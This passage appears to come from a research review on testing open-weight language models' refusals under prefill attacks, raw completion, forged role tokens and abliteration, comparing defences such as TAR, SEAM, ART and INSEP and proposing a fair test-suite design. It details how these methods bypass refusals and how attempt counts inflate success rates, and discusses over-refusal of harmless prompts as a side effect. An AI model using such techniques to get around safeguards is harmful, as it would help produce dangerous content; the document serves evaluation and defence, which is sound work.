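Harmless fine-tuning also weakens this training. After 50 steps on ordinary instructions, the recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate at 100 tokens dropped from 90% to 10%. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) describes a later method for restoring deep refusals after this kind of damage, but prefills still succeeded 44.5% of the time. Many people download open weights to fine-tune them, so a good prefill score for the published model may not hold for the versions in use a month later.

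Zhang and colleagues propose a check during generation instead of more training. At intervals, their software inserts the assistant's role marker into the reply and runs a simple classifier on the model's activations there. The classifier flagged nearly all harmful continuations, even after 2,500 tokens, which fits Kwon's finding that a prefilled model can still detect the harm in a request. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who controls the software can remove the check, so it suits hosted services.

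### The reasoning stage and pre-training

Two methods train models to recover from bad reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) describes prefilling bad reasoning during reinforcement learning and rewarding the model for recovering from it. The prefilled reasoning is unsafe for harmful requests and needlessly cautious for harmless ones. *AdvChain* (2025) describes fine-tuning on written examples of the same two errors followed by their correction. Training in both directions makes sense because a model that only practises moving from help to refusal may come to refuse too much.

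The closest evidence on raw completion comes from *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), which added short reflections on safety to a model's pre-training text. The resulting base model, which had no chat training, gave harmful answers on 2.92% of jailbreak tests, compared with 9.89% for a comparison model, and a variant reached 1.01%. A refusal learned this early shouldn't depend on a chat template, though the changes measured were small and the starting rate was already low. None of the other training studies tested its model without a template, and none trained against imitated role tokens.

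### Defences for published weights

Other defences are meant to counter fine-tuning that removes a downloaded model's refusals. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked whether two of these defences, TAR and SEAM, also hold against attacks that involve no fine-tuning. TAR simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and teaches the model to keep refusing afterwards. SEAM arranges the weights so that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's general ability.

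The researchers attacked both with abliteration and with a single stock prefill. The table gives the range of attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct across three sets of harmful requests (BeaverTails, AdvBench and HarmBench).

| Defence | No attack | Stock prefill | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5–13% | 10–20% | 85–97% |
| SEAM | 0–2% | 6–10% | 73–96% |
| TAR | 4–29% | 9–27% | 26–62% |

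*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, an abstract at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, appears to describe the same study and reports a rise from "under 10%" to between 16% and 97%. Almost all of that rise comes from abliteration. The prefill raised the rate by single digits in every row for this model, and on HarmBench it added nothing to TAR's unusually high starting rate of 29%. The 97% is for the undefended model, and the highest rate for a defended one was 96%.

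SEAM failed badly against abliteration. TAR held up better, but the paper's results conflict on how much better. For abliteration of the TAR model on HarmBench, the main comparison gives 33%, while a later table that is supposed to use the same full search gives 77%. TAR also made the model much less capable. It scored 47.4% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, against 68.0% for the original, and some of its apparent resistance may come from answering everything less well.

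The small effect of the prefill is somewhat suspect. Abliteration had up to 96 configurations per request and counted as successful if any of them worked, while the prefill had one wording and one try. Jiang and colleagues earlier got harmful answers to 84.2% of the AdvBench requests from Llama-3-8B with a similar opener, while Kuo and colleagues got 10% from the undefended Llama-3.1-8B on the same set. The models and judges differ, and neither study explains the gap. Smaller models were also easier to attack. The attack success rate on BeaverTails for the 3-billion-parameter SEAM model was 41% under abliteration alone and 80% with the prefill added.

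Kuo and colleagues propose their own defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). During training, ART abliterates a copy of the model and then updates the real weights to make harmful answers less likely in that copy. On a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, ART cut abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49% and the prefill's from 20% to 5%. Refusals of harmless instructions rose from 0% to 11%.

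### INSEP

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, also set out to stop abliteration, but they trained against prefills as well. Abliteration finds the refusal direction by averaging the model's internal numbers over harmful requests and over harmless ones and taking the difference. INSEP trains the model to shrink

separation = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the averages for harmful and harmless requests along that direction, and v₁ and v₂ measure their spread. When the averages nearly coincide, an attacker's estimate of the direction contains little worth removing.

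Three other terms in the training objective preserve the model's behaviour. One rewards its original refusals, another its original answers to harmless requests, and the last a refusal after an agreeable opener. The researchers wrote 86 openers for the last term, from formal to terse, including numbered steps, headings and the start of a code block. Each training step draws one at random for each harmful request. The test openers differed from these, and each was either a short agreement followed by a line break or a heading made from the request.

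Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six published defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. The attacks were prefilling and four ways of abliterating a model: the standard method, a version with an added offset (ACE), one that removes several directions (SOM), and an automated search for the best edit (Heretic). A classifier scored each reply for harm from 0 to 1. The table shows these scores, not attack success rates, averaged over the eight models for some of the defences. LAT trains a model to withstand disturbances to its internal activations.

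| Defence | Prefill | Standard | ACE | SOM | Heretic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.339 | 0.455 | 0.462 | 0.418 | 0.820 |
| INSEP | 0.036 | 0.080 | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.081 |
| LAT | 0.003 | 0.436 | 0.043 | 0.139 | 0.506 |
| ART | 0.286 | 0.368 | 0.386 | 0.351 | 0.371 |

INSEP resisted prefilling better than it resisted any other attack, and its prefill term accounts for only part of this. On Qwen2.5-7B, harm under prefilling was 0.101 for the undefended model, 0.062 for INSEP without the prefill term and 0.022 with it. Adding the same term to another defence, ReFAT, cut its prefill harm from 0.532 to 0.199, which was still worse than no defence.

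Qwen2.5-7B trained with ART had a prefill harm of 0.302, about three times that of the undefended model, although ART had made prefill attacks succeed less often in its creators' test on Gemma. A result from one model and one judge is therefore weak evidence of how the same training will affect another model.

With INSEP, Phi-4 refused about 22% of harmless test prompts, though Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on such prompts rose only from about 5% to 6%. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters was about as harmful with INSEP (a harm score of 0.717) as without it (0.727).

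### Learned openers or lasting refusal

A low success rate after this kind of training could have at least three explanations. The model may refuse however far a harmful answer has already gone, it may refuse only after openers like those in its training, or it may have become worse at answering anything. LAT has by far the lowest prefill score in the table, but on the smallest Llama model it refused over 85% of harmless prompts. ART's harm was low on that model partly because it evaded 163 of 500 harmful prompts, for example by claiming not to understand the question. Brugere and colleagues therefore multiply their safety score by the lowest of three quality measures, so that a broken model can't rank first.

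Separating the other two explanations requires a test that the training didn't prepare the model for. INSEP's separate test openers rule out the simplest form of memorising, in which the model reacts to 86 exact strings. But like the training openers, they are short and agreeable, and both pools include headings. INSEP's score shows that the refusal carries over to new wording of the same kind, but not whether the model would refuse when the supplied text is a partial harmful answer, as in the recovery examples. Those examples contain harmful text and no agreeable openers, so it would be useful to run each method's test on the model trained with the other.

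Measuring the attack success rate on different kinds and lengths of supplied text would tell the explanations apart. Suppose a developer trains on short openers and measures a rate of 3%. If the rate stays near 3% for unfamiliar kinds of opener, and for harmful text of 50, 500 and 2,000 tokens, the refusal persists. If it jumps to 40% as soon as the text stops resembling the training data, the model has learned the openers. The Gemma results fall in between. When the supplied text was five times as long as the longest used in recovery training, the recovery-trained model still refused about half the time, while the ordinary model almost never did. But its refusal rate had fallen from 90%, so the behaviour still depended on the length of the supplied text.

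Some researchers already use prefills to look behind a good score. For *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026), the researchers found that models passed the standard tests almost perfectly after safety training, so they added prefills to suppress the easy opening refusals and then calculated

ratio = success rate on unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak / success rate on familiar kinds

A lower ratio means the training carries over better. Their method, which aims to teach a safe role instead of refusal phrases, had lower ratios than standard fine-tuning on most models. A report should give both rates along with the ratio, because a model with rates of 2% and 0.5% has a ratio of 4 but is much safer than one with rates of 40% and 20%, which has a ratio of 2.

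### When the model should continue

Recovery training teaches a model to abandon text already in its own turn. But programmers who prefill a reply to set its format, and people who resume a reply that was cut off, need the model to continue that text.

The recovery objective offers some protection. Its harmless half trains the model to predict every token of an answer from the tokens before it, and so to continue harmless text from every position. But the model wrote those answers itself, and people often use legitimate prefills to make it start in a way it otherwise wouldn't, such as with an opening brace or a fictional character's line.

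INSEP carries a greater risk. Its 86 openers appear only before refusals, and no harmless training example has a supplied opener, so the model could learn to refuse any request that comes with one. The openers include the start of a code block, which DeepSeek's documentation uses to demonstrate prefilling to customers. Brugere and colleagues measured refusals of harmless requests without any prefill, so their tests would miss this problem if it exists. The AlpacaEval comparison for the recovery examples also used no prefills.

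A direct measure would be the abandonment rate, the share of harmless requests on which the model drops or contradicts the supplied text:

added cost = abandonment rate after training − abandonment rate before training

Both rates need to be measured with the same prefills. Struppek and colleagues found that prefills alone can lower a model's accuracy on harmless questions, and a tester who skipped the measurement before the refusal training would blame the training for that loss.

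The reasoning-stage methods raise a similar question. Training a model to discard both unsafe and over-cautious notes should reduce needless refusals, but it also teaches the model to discount reasoning that others supply. The model may then ignore partial reasoning that a programmer fills in for an honest purpose.

Harmful-looking text with a legitimate purpose is the hardest case. A novelist may use a model to continue a chapter from the middle of a threatening letter, and a security analyst may use one to continue an incident report that quotes attack code. A model trained to refuse however much harmful text comes before will sometimes stop there, because the same behavior that earns it a good safety score also applies to these texts. Training it to continue such texts would reduce the error, but could also teach it to finish harmful answers framed as fiction or as reports.

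## Should these conditions be routine? The argument premise by premise

Outside testers have found models that refuse nearly every direct request and answer nearly every prefilled one. The obvious conclusion is that developers should publish both results. The reasoning behind it has several steps, though, and a person could accept some and reject others:

1. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can use prefills, raw completion or forged role markers without training the model and without special skill.
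2. Results in the default condition do not predict results under these inputs.
3. Readers take a reported refusal rate as evidence about the released model.
4. A safety report that gives only default results therefore misleads its readers.

Steps 1 to 3 are factual claims, and the evidence for them is uneven. Step 4 is supposed to follow from them.

### How easy the inputs are to use

Struppek and colleagues write that prefilling takes minimal code, and several hosted services offer it as a feature. Leaving out the template takes one setting in a program such as Ollama. Neither method needs the training data, the hardware or the know-how that fine-tuning requires.

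Finding a good prefill is harder than typing one. In the 50-model study, a stock agreement worked on about a fifth of requests, while the best strategy worked on nearly three quarters. The researchers had an abliterated 27-billion-parameter Gemma model write the prefills for 20 of the 23 strategies, because an ordinary model might have refused. Anyone can download that model, but a user who does already has an uncensored model, though a weaker one. The prefill also took FAR.AI's testers longer against DeepSeek-V4-Pro than a jailbreak prompt that was already public. The claim about skill therefore holds for people who copy a working prefill but is somewhat overstated for those who have to find one.

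The argument for routine reporting applies to prefills and raw completion, but it fits forged role markers badly because the people who would need to forge them don't run the model. Reporting tests of forged markers therefore needs a separate justification, based on the risks to companies that host the model.

### Whether default results predict the others

Testing with prefills adds information because readers can't work out a model's prefilled attack success rate from its default one. Prefills raise the rate by very different amounts in different models. Kimi K3.1 Pro's rate went from 0.3% to as much as 99.4%, while other models' rates rose far less.

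Default results don't reliably show how models would rank under the other conditions. In the 50-model study, Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3-Next Thinking were among the most reliable refusers in ordinary chat, but the best single prefill strategy worked on over 90% of requests for Kimi and about 32% for Qwen. A reader with only the default results would have thought the two about equally safe. The results do sometimes agree, as with gpt-oss-120b, which resisted both direct requests and general prefills comparatively well when its reasoning stage was in place.

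The evidence on raw completion supports the same conclusion, but it comes from small, older models, such as the Llama and Gemma models whose rates were similar by default and very different without the template.

A more serious doubt is whether a strong jailbreak prompt, sent as an ordinary message, would predict the prefill result. If it did, developers could report only the jailbreak result and run the same test on closed models. A jailbreak prompt worked as well as a prefill on DeepSeek-V4-Pro but clearly worse on GLM-5.3. These two results don't settle the question, so the evidence supports adversarial testing in general more firmly than it supports testing with these particular inputs.

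### What readers take from a refusal rate

Developers do offer refusal rates as evidence about risk. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe this as the usual way to estimate possible harms in recent open-weight releases, citing Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3. They call the rates a useful signal, but say the key flaw is that they describe only the released version of the model, which attackers can change.

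Nobody seems to have asked readers whether they accept the rates as evidence. The closest research looks at what developers write. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card and 376 had fields specific to safety. The safety sections often gave only general warnings that the model may produce harmful content, and left out the test procedure and the adversarial conditions under which safety gets worse. Download numbers explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of governance-related keywords, so more popular models did not have fuller documentation by this measure. The measure is crude, because a card can mention biological weapons without reporting any test.

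Chae and colleagues also argue that disclosure should work better for models than it has for nutrition labels and privacy notices, because the people who build on open-weight models are technically capable. This counts against the claim that readers misunderstand refusal rates, since a capable reader knows that the rates come from ordinary chat and that a local user has other options. But that reader still can't tell whether the rate under a prefill is 32% or 99%.

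Whether the default result misleads readers depends on why they are reading the report. It doesn't mislead a company that wants a model for customer service, but it can badly mislead an official judging whether a release would help people make weapons.

### Whether the conclusion follows

The conclusion that these conditions should be routine follows for some reports. A refusal rate measured in ordinary chat may be accurate, but it is misleading when the developer cites it as evidence that publishing the weights is safe.

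The argument also has a gap, because a developer that publishes no safety results misleads nobody in this sense. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, found that DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation for R1. If the only fault is a misleading report, the duty to test falls on the developers that already report the most, and any of them could escape it by publishing less.

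To close the gap, the argument needs another premise, that developers owe the public this information whether or not they have made any claim. The best support for this premise is that a release can't be undone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. The company returned GPT-4o to an earlier version after an update made it excessively flattering, but nobody could recall gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month. A developer that can't correct a mistake after release has a stronger duty to look for one beforehand and report what it finds.

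### Objections to the tests

People who think these tests don't matter most often point to abliteration. "Every open-weight model has an abliterated version of it," Peter Garraghan, the founder of Mindgard, told CBS News. If he is right, anyone who wants a model that never refuses can download one, and how refusals fail under a prefill matters little.

This objection applies equally to the default refusal rate. A developer who believes that refusals can't restrain local users has no reason to publish any refusal rate as evidence about misuse, and one who publishes the default rate anyway can't cite abliteration as a reason to omit the worse rate. Unlike abliteration, prefills work on the official files from the day of release, and on hosted services that offer prefilling but serve only the official weights. Whether prefilled answers are as good as an abliterated copy's depends on the model.

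A safety report is meant to describe what the model does with harmful requests, whether or not anyone would call the behaviour a defect. This is a reply to another objection, that a model that continues a harmful prefill is working as intended because a language model is supposed to continue the text it is given. The objection is largely correct as a description of the mechanism, and Kwon's experiments on base models support it. But if continuation is the expected result, developers should find it easy to predict and have little reason to leave it out of the report.

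OpenAI has accepted a similar principle for another of its open models, gpt-oss-safeguard, which is one of the judges in the 50-model study. OpenAI built it to label text and advises against using it as a chatbot. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* says OpenAI tested it in chat anyway, because the weights are open and someone could use it that way. Cisco's *how safe are gpt oss safeguard models* gives the same reason for attacking these models in conversation, though Cisco is a security vendor with an interest in showing weaknesses. A developer that tests an unintended use because it is possible would need another reason to skip prefills, which much of the software that runs open-weight models supports by design.

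A third complaint is statistical. If prefills succeed nearly 100% of the time on every model, the results can't tell a careful developer from a careless one. Part of this comes from the number of attempts. Suppose a model answers request i harmfully with probability pᵢ on each independent try. After k tries, the expected attack success rate is the average over all requests of

1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

Suppose one model has a 5% chance of complying with any request on each try, and another has a 30% chance. After five tries, the chance that the model has complied at least once is 23% for the first and 83% for the second, so the first clearly refuses more. After 115 tries, both are above 99%. This is part of the reason the any-strategy rates in the 50-model study cluster near 100%. The best-strategy rates are much further apart.

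Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates can be compared only if both accurately estimate the same quantity. That quantity depends on what counts as success, which population of harmful requests the test represents, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources. They liken a mismatch to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Two models with the same single-try rate can also differ over repeated tries. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each request on every try, the success rate reaches 97% after five tries. If it always answers half the requests and never answers the rest, the rate stays at 50%. When the researchers repeatedly sampled replies to 100 harmful prompts, the average single-try rate changed little across most settings for randomness,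 but the spread between prompts changed a great deal. Their analysis leaves out attacks that need access to the weights, but the reasoning also applies to prefills.

These are reasons to fix the conditions before ranking models, but a near-100% result can still be useful. If every model in a comparison fails under prefills, refusals are not a reason to prefer one of them for a use where prefills are available.

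Publishing a known test also encourages developers to train against it, and a model can learn to refuse familiar openers without refusing much else. Casper and colleagues, writing about tests that involve changing the model, worry instead that a lack of common tests could let developers game the evaluations with superficial safeguards. Both worries are reasonable, and without a common list each developer can choose an easy test. Developers can also train against ordinary refusal benchmarks, but nobody concludes that they should stop reporting refusals.

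The last objection is that published rates may help attackers. Attackers can use the rates to choose which model to download, but they could also find a compliant model by trying a few, and the rates don't show them what to write. Wallace and colleagues faced a harder version of this problem because they were describing how to make a model more dangerous. They judged that the benefit of openness outweighed the risk, and published a general account of the training but kept the resulting weights private. Struppek and colleagues came to a similar view and censored the harmful replies they printed.

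In ordinary software security, a researcher often keeps a flaw secret until the maker has fixed it. This practice works poorly for downloaded weights, because a fix reaches only the people who choose to install a new version. Developers therefore have good reason to run the tests before release, when secrecy is still useful and retraining can still help everyone.

### Whether capability matters more: OpenAI's fine-tuning study

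Another objection is that developers should stop relying on refusals because they fail. Once the weights are out, what matters is what the model can do for someone who has removed its refusals. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, published with the model in August 2025, is the most developed attempt to measure this before a release.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that rigorous testing of an open release should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify the model, including fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues therefore imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss-120b further in two stages.

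In the first stage, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its score on the GPQA science questions. In the second stage, they tried to raise its ability in a dangerous field. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges, let it run commands on a computer, and blocked websites that held the solutions.

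The baseline was OpenAI o3, a closed model that the company had rated below "High" on its own scale of dangerous capability. In biology, "High" means that a model meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with browsing. Training improved its cybersecurity performance slightly at most. Every version scored below o3 on the hardest challenges, and none solved any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, and the results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

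Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and some results had wide margins of error. They did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. They also warn that a series of releases could bring open models to dangerous levels of capability even if each is only slightly better than the last. By 2026, GLM-5.3 was building working exploits for a web browser, so the reassuring finding about gpt-oss is weak evidence about the strongest open models released since.

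The released gpt-oss scored 0 on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. After fine-tuning, it scored above the approximate level of human experts. Capability tests therefore need a way past refusals, or they will count refusals as lack of knowledge. For the rival models, the researchers used jailbreaks and repeated sampling. Prefills are another easy way to get past refusals, and a developer that uses them in capability tests could publish how often they worked.

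gpt-oss never refused on the cybersecurity tests, so a prefill could not have reduced refusals there. A developer can reasonably skip the input tests in a field where its model already complies.

Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals completely shows the most an attacker could get from it, while a prefill test shows how much work an ordinary user would need to do to reach that maximum. The worst-case score would be the same whether the model needed an expensive training run to become harmful or only a few typed words.

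Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, combine the two factors into one number:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The score combines a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology with its rate of compliance with open-ended dangerous requests. The "safety gap" is the difference in this score before and after someone removes the model's safeguards. For Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the gap widened with size because larger models knew more. The score is rough, since a model that guesses at random still gets some multiple-choice questions right. The toolkit removes safeguards by fine-tuning and by suppressing refusal-related activations. It doesn't include prefills, but a tester could put the compliance rate under a prefill into the same formula.

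### What the tests cost

Struppek and colleagues' design gives a useful upper estimate of the testing burden. It uses 20,585 prefilled replies per model, and the matched baseline doubles that number. The researchers capped each reply at 4,096 tokens.

| Test of one model | Replies | Tokens if every reply reached the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 179 requests, 115 prefilled attempts | 20,585 | 84 million |
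| The same with a matched baseline | 41,170 | 169 million |
| The same for 179 requests plus the 313 in StrongREJECT | 113,160 | 464 million |
| 179 requests, one strategy with 5 variants, matched baseline | 1,790 | 7 million |

At an illustrative speed of 2,000 tokens per second, the 169 million tokens would take just under a day. Real totals should be lower, since many refusals are short. Two judge models must then read every reply. A tester can reuse the prefills for other models, so they mostly need to be written only once. Checking the judges by hand may take more effort than running the model, and this also limits how many conditions a small team can add.

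The full design would be a nuisance for a university group that publishes a small model, but a minor expense for a company that trains models with hundreds of billions of parameters. It also costs far less than a worst-case study that assumes an attacker budget in the millions. Chae and colleagues take seriously the concern that long lists of required disclosures crowd out useful information, and they leave safety benchmarks optional in their proposed model card template. For prefills, even the smallest design in the table would have exposed a model whose safeguards are as easy to bypass as Kimi K3.1 Pro's.

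### Who should run them

Developers are the only people who can always test before release, when a bad result can still lead to more training or a delay. They know the template and can check every input format. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that developers also have a reason to publish good results and withhold bad ones, and suggest remedies that include outside audits and verification by the sites that host the models.

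Outside testers have less reason to flatter a model and can run the same test on many models, which a fair comparison needs. If ten developers each choose their own requests, judge and number of attempts, their results may all be accurate but not comparable. But outsiders usually get the weights when everyone else does. CBS News reported on a July 2026 letter in which more than 70 companies defended open weights, partly because they let people find and fix vulnerabilities. Open weights do let people find vulnerabilities, but a fix doesn't reach copies that people have already downloaded.

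Outsiders can also have their own interests, as Anthropic did when it tested GLM-5.3, and they can have legal worries. According to Casper and colleagues, some major open-weight developers don't consistently promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety researchers, and even put legal or technical obstacles in their way. Bowen and colleagues want government AI security institutes to have access, under strict security, to models before safety measures are applied, so that they can check companies' claims. For input tests, the institutes would also need the safety-trained version, because that version has the refusals to test.

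It makes the most sense for developers to run the tests before release and publish them, and for outsiders to repeat them afterwards on the published files. Repeating the tests is much easier for open-weight models than for closed ones, because outsiders don't need permission to run the model and can use exactly the files the developer used.

### Three positions on what to require

Nobody appears to have argued in print that every safety report on an open-weight model should include results under these inputs. Bowen and colleagues come closest. They ask companies to report both what a model can do before safety measures and how well it refuses afterwards, including under adversarial attack, but they don't mention prefills, raw completion or forged markers. Struppek and colleagues urge developers to build better defences against prefills, but that request concerns training rather than reporting.

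Casper and colleagues call for evaluations under tampering, meaning fine-tuning, steering a model's internal activations, editing or pruning its weights, and similar changes. In the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models from 2025, they found such evaluations only for gpt-oss, though they note that a developer may test without reporting it. Their main text doesn't discuss prefills. They also exclude black-box evaluations, which test a model only through its inputs and outputs, because these apply to closed models as well. Prefills fall between the two categories because they don't change the weights, and so aren't tampering in this sense, but they require control over the reply that some closed services don't offer.

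A narrower position is that developers should report these results only when they present refusals as a safeguard. Nobody seems to hold this one in print either, although it follows most directly from the four-step argument. A developer could avoid the tests by stating plainly that refusals won't restrain people who run the model themselves, which would be honest and useful to readers. The weakness, already described, is that a developer could also avoid the tests by saying nothing. People would also dispute what counts as presenting refusals as a safeguard. A table of refusal rates on weapons requests, printed without comment under the heading "Safety", should count, because it has little other purpose.

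The third position would replace refusal tests with capability tests. Wallace and colleagues make the best arguments for it but don't go that far. They call refusal rates a useful signal and point readers to the ordinary safety evaluations in the gpt-oss model card. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that assessing the worst case for open-weight models requires analysing the harm they could do after malicious fine-tuning. It adds that researchers still don't know how to estimate the worst case rigorously, which is a good reason not to make capability tests the only evidence.

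In a case study by Bowen and colleagues, the closed models o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70% to 75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests based on those questions and o1 with less than 15%. Testing only capability would not have revealed this difference.

How much the input tests add depends on the capability result. A developer whose model can't give dangerous help even after determined fine-tuning could fairly leave the prefill rate out of the severe-harms part of its report. For a model as capable as GLM-5.3, the prefill rate shows how little effort a user needs to get dangerous help from it.

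## How a fair test suite would be specified

Two careful testers can run the same model on the same harmful requests and publish very different attack success rates, because "we tested prefills" leaves a dozen choices open. Struppek and colleagues made most of these choices for prefills in their 50-model study, so it is a good starting point. A suite that also covers raw completion and imitated role tokens requires several more.

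### Conditions

The table lists the conditions such a suite needs and what goes wrong without each one.

| Condition | What the model receives | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The developer's template, no prefill | Readers can't tell how much any other input changed |
| Reasoning skipped | The template with an empty reasoning stage, no prefill | The effect of the missing reasoning counts as the effect of the prefill |
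| Generic prefill | The same stock opener for every request | Readers can't see what the least effort achieves |
| Request-specific prefill | An opener that names the topic of the request | A model that resists only stock openers looks robust |
| Model-specific prefill | An opener that the testers wrote for this model | A model that general prefills don't fit looks robust |
| Partial template | The template without role markers, and separately without end-of-turn tokens | Testers miss weak points between the full template and none |
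| Raw completion | The request as plain text | Readers learn nothing about use without the template |
| Imitated role tokens | Forged markers in the user's message, once as real control tokens and once as ordinary text | Companies that host the model can't tell whether their tokenizer settings matter |

For a model with a reasoning stage, testers need to run the generic and request-specific prefills twice, once at the start of the reasoning and once at the start of the final answer. Changing the position moved gpt-oss-120b's result from 25% to nearly 100%. Testers also need to state how they tried to make the model skip its reasoning. Struppek and colleagues tried both leaving the reasoning section empty and removing it, and gpt-oss generally gave more detailed harmful answers with the empty section. Recent Qwen3 models largely reasoned anyway, so a tester who doesn't read the output could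 record reasoning as skipped when the model had reasoned at length.

The specification has to give the exact input, including every space, because adding a single space weakened refusals in several of the models that Lin and colleagues tested. For raw completion, it should state whether the model gets the request alone or under a plain heading, because even a plain heading can signal that an answer should follow.

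The evidence leaves open whether an ordinary message can do as much damage as a prefill. If testers add a row for a public jailbreak prompt sent in the default template, readers can see how much more damage a user can do with that model by controlling the reply.

### Requests, and time to adapt

A fixed public set of requests prevents developers from choosing easy ones, provided that it contains requests a model should refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study whose 160 "harmful" prompts included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. Models in the study answered 31% to 52% of the 160 prompts on the first try without any attack, but this is weak evidence about their safety because some of the prompts did not warrant refusal.

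Near-duplicate requests make a test look larger than it is. For this reason, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, used only 50 of the 520 AdvBench requests. Even those 50 include a request to develop a video game that glorifies war, which is distasteful but much less harmful than a request for bomb instructions. The 179 ClearHarm requests are unambiguously harmful, but they focus on weapons, so a report that uses them alone provides little evidence about fraud or harassment.

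Developers can train on a public test set, deliberately or by accident, so the suite should also include a private one. The private set should contain its own prefills as well as its own requests, since a model can learn either. Open weights make this set easier to keep secret, because an outside tester can run the model locally without sending the private requests to the developer.

If attacks succeed more often on the held-out set than on the public one, that suggests the model has learned the public set, though the held-out requests may just be easier to get answered. Testers can check by running both sets on models released before the public set existed. If those models show the same gap, the requests differ in difficulty.

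Testers also need a small development set, separate from both, for writing and choosing prefills. Struppek and colleagues compute their best-strategy rate by picking the best strategy after seeing the results on the test requests. They compute their matched baseline the same way, which keeps the comparison fair, but both figures come out somewhat high. Choosing prefills on development requests and reporting results on new ones avoids this inflation.

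A test suite should set a time limit for writing model-specific prefills. Struppek and colleagues wrote theirs for gpt-oss-120b after reading its replies to borderline requests outside the test set. If another developer reports that a tailored prefill worked on 10% of requests, the model could be robust, or the developer could have spent only twenty minutes writing the prefill. Readers can judge this better if the report gives the hours spent, the number of people and their experience, and the number of candidate prefills they tried. Reporting the success rate after one hour and again after eight would also show whether more time was still raising it.

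### Attempts

The baseline must get as many tries as the attack. If each try independently succeeds 2% of the time, the probability that a request succeeds at least once is

- 2% in one try
- 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6% in five tries
- 1 − 0.98¹¹⁵ = 90% in 115 tries

If prefills had no effect and every attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, a tester could still report a rise from 2% to about 90%. This would happen if the tester tried 115 prefills on each request, counted the request as a success when any of them worked, and compared the result with a single ordinary message.

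Chouldechova and colleagues point to a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method, using the best of 392 replies to each request, and 31% for a rival, using one reply. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent the 160 mostly mild prompts, unchanged, to Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 times each, with a setting that makes replies very random. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

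Repeated tries also matter for requests that are clearly harmful. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused all 50 AdvBench requests on the first try. When they sent each request 100 times at the default randomness setting of the program Ollama, a judge model found at least one harmful answer for 50% of the requests. An informal check by hand gave about 42%. The number of tries allowed can also change which attack ranks higher. On the Vicuna model, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 tries, while an attack that wraps the request in a story succeeded 32% of the time with one try. With at most five tries each, the story attack succeeded 66% of the time and the rewriting attack 16%. The researchers caution that the change also cut the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could run, so the number of tries may not explain the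 whole reversal.

Real requests differ in difficulty, so testers have to measure the 115-try rate instead of calculating it from the average one-try rate. This requires no extra sampling, because the same 115 replies give the rates for one, five and 115 tries. Testers should also keep the model's normal randomness. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so all 115 replies to an identical input would be nearly the same and the extra tries would add little.

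The eight kinds of input expand to 12 rows for a reasoning model, so trying each of 179 requests 115 times per row produces 247,020 replies. If every reply reached 4,096 tokens, generating them at 2,000 tokens per second would take about six days. Five tries per request would take about six hours. A small team can reasonably stop at five, as long as its report states that budget for every row.

When a suite includes many prefills, the best one and the whole list answer different questions. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) defines two measures for this:

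variant sensitivity = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate

union coverage = share of requests on which at least one variant works

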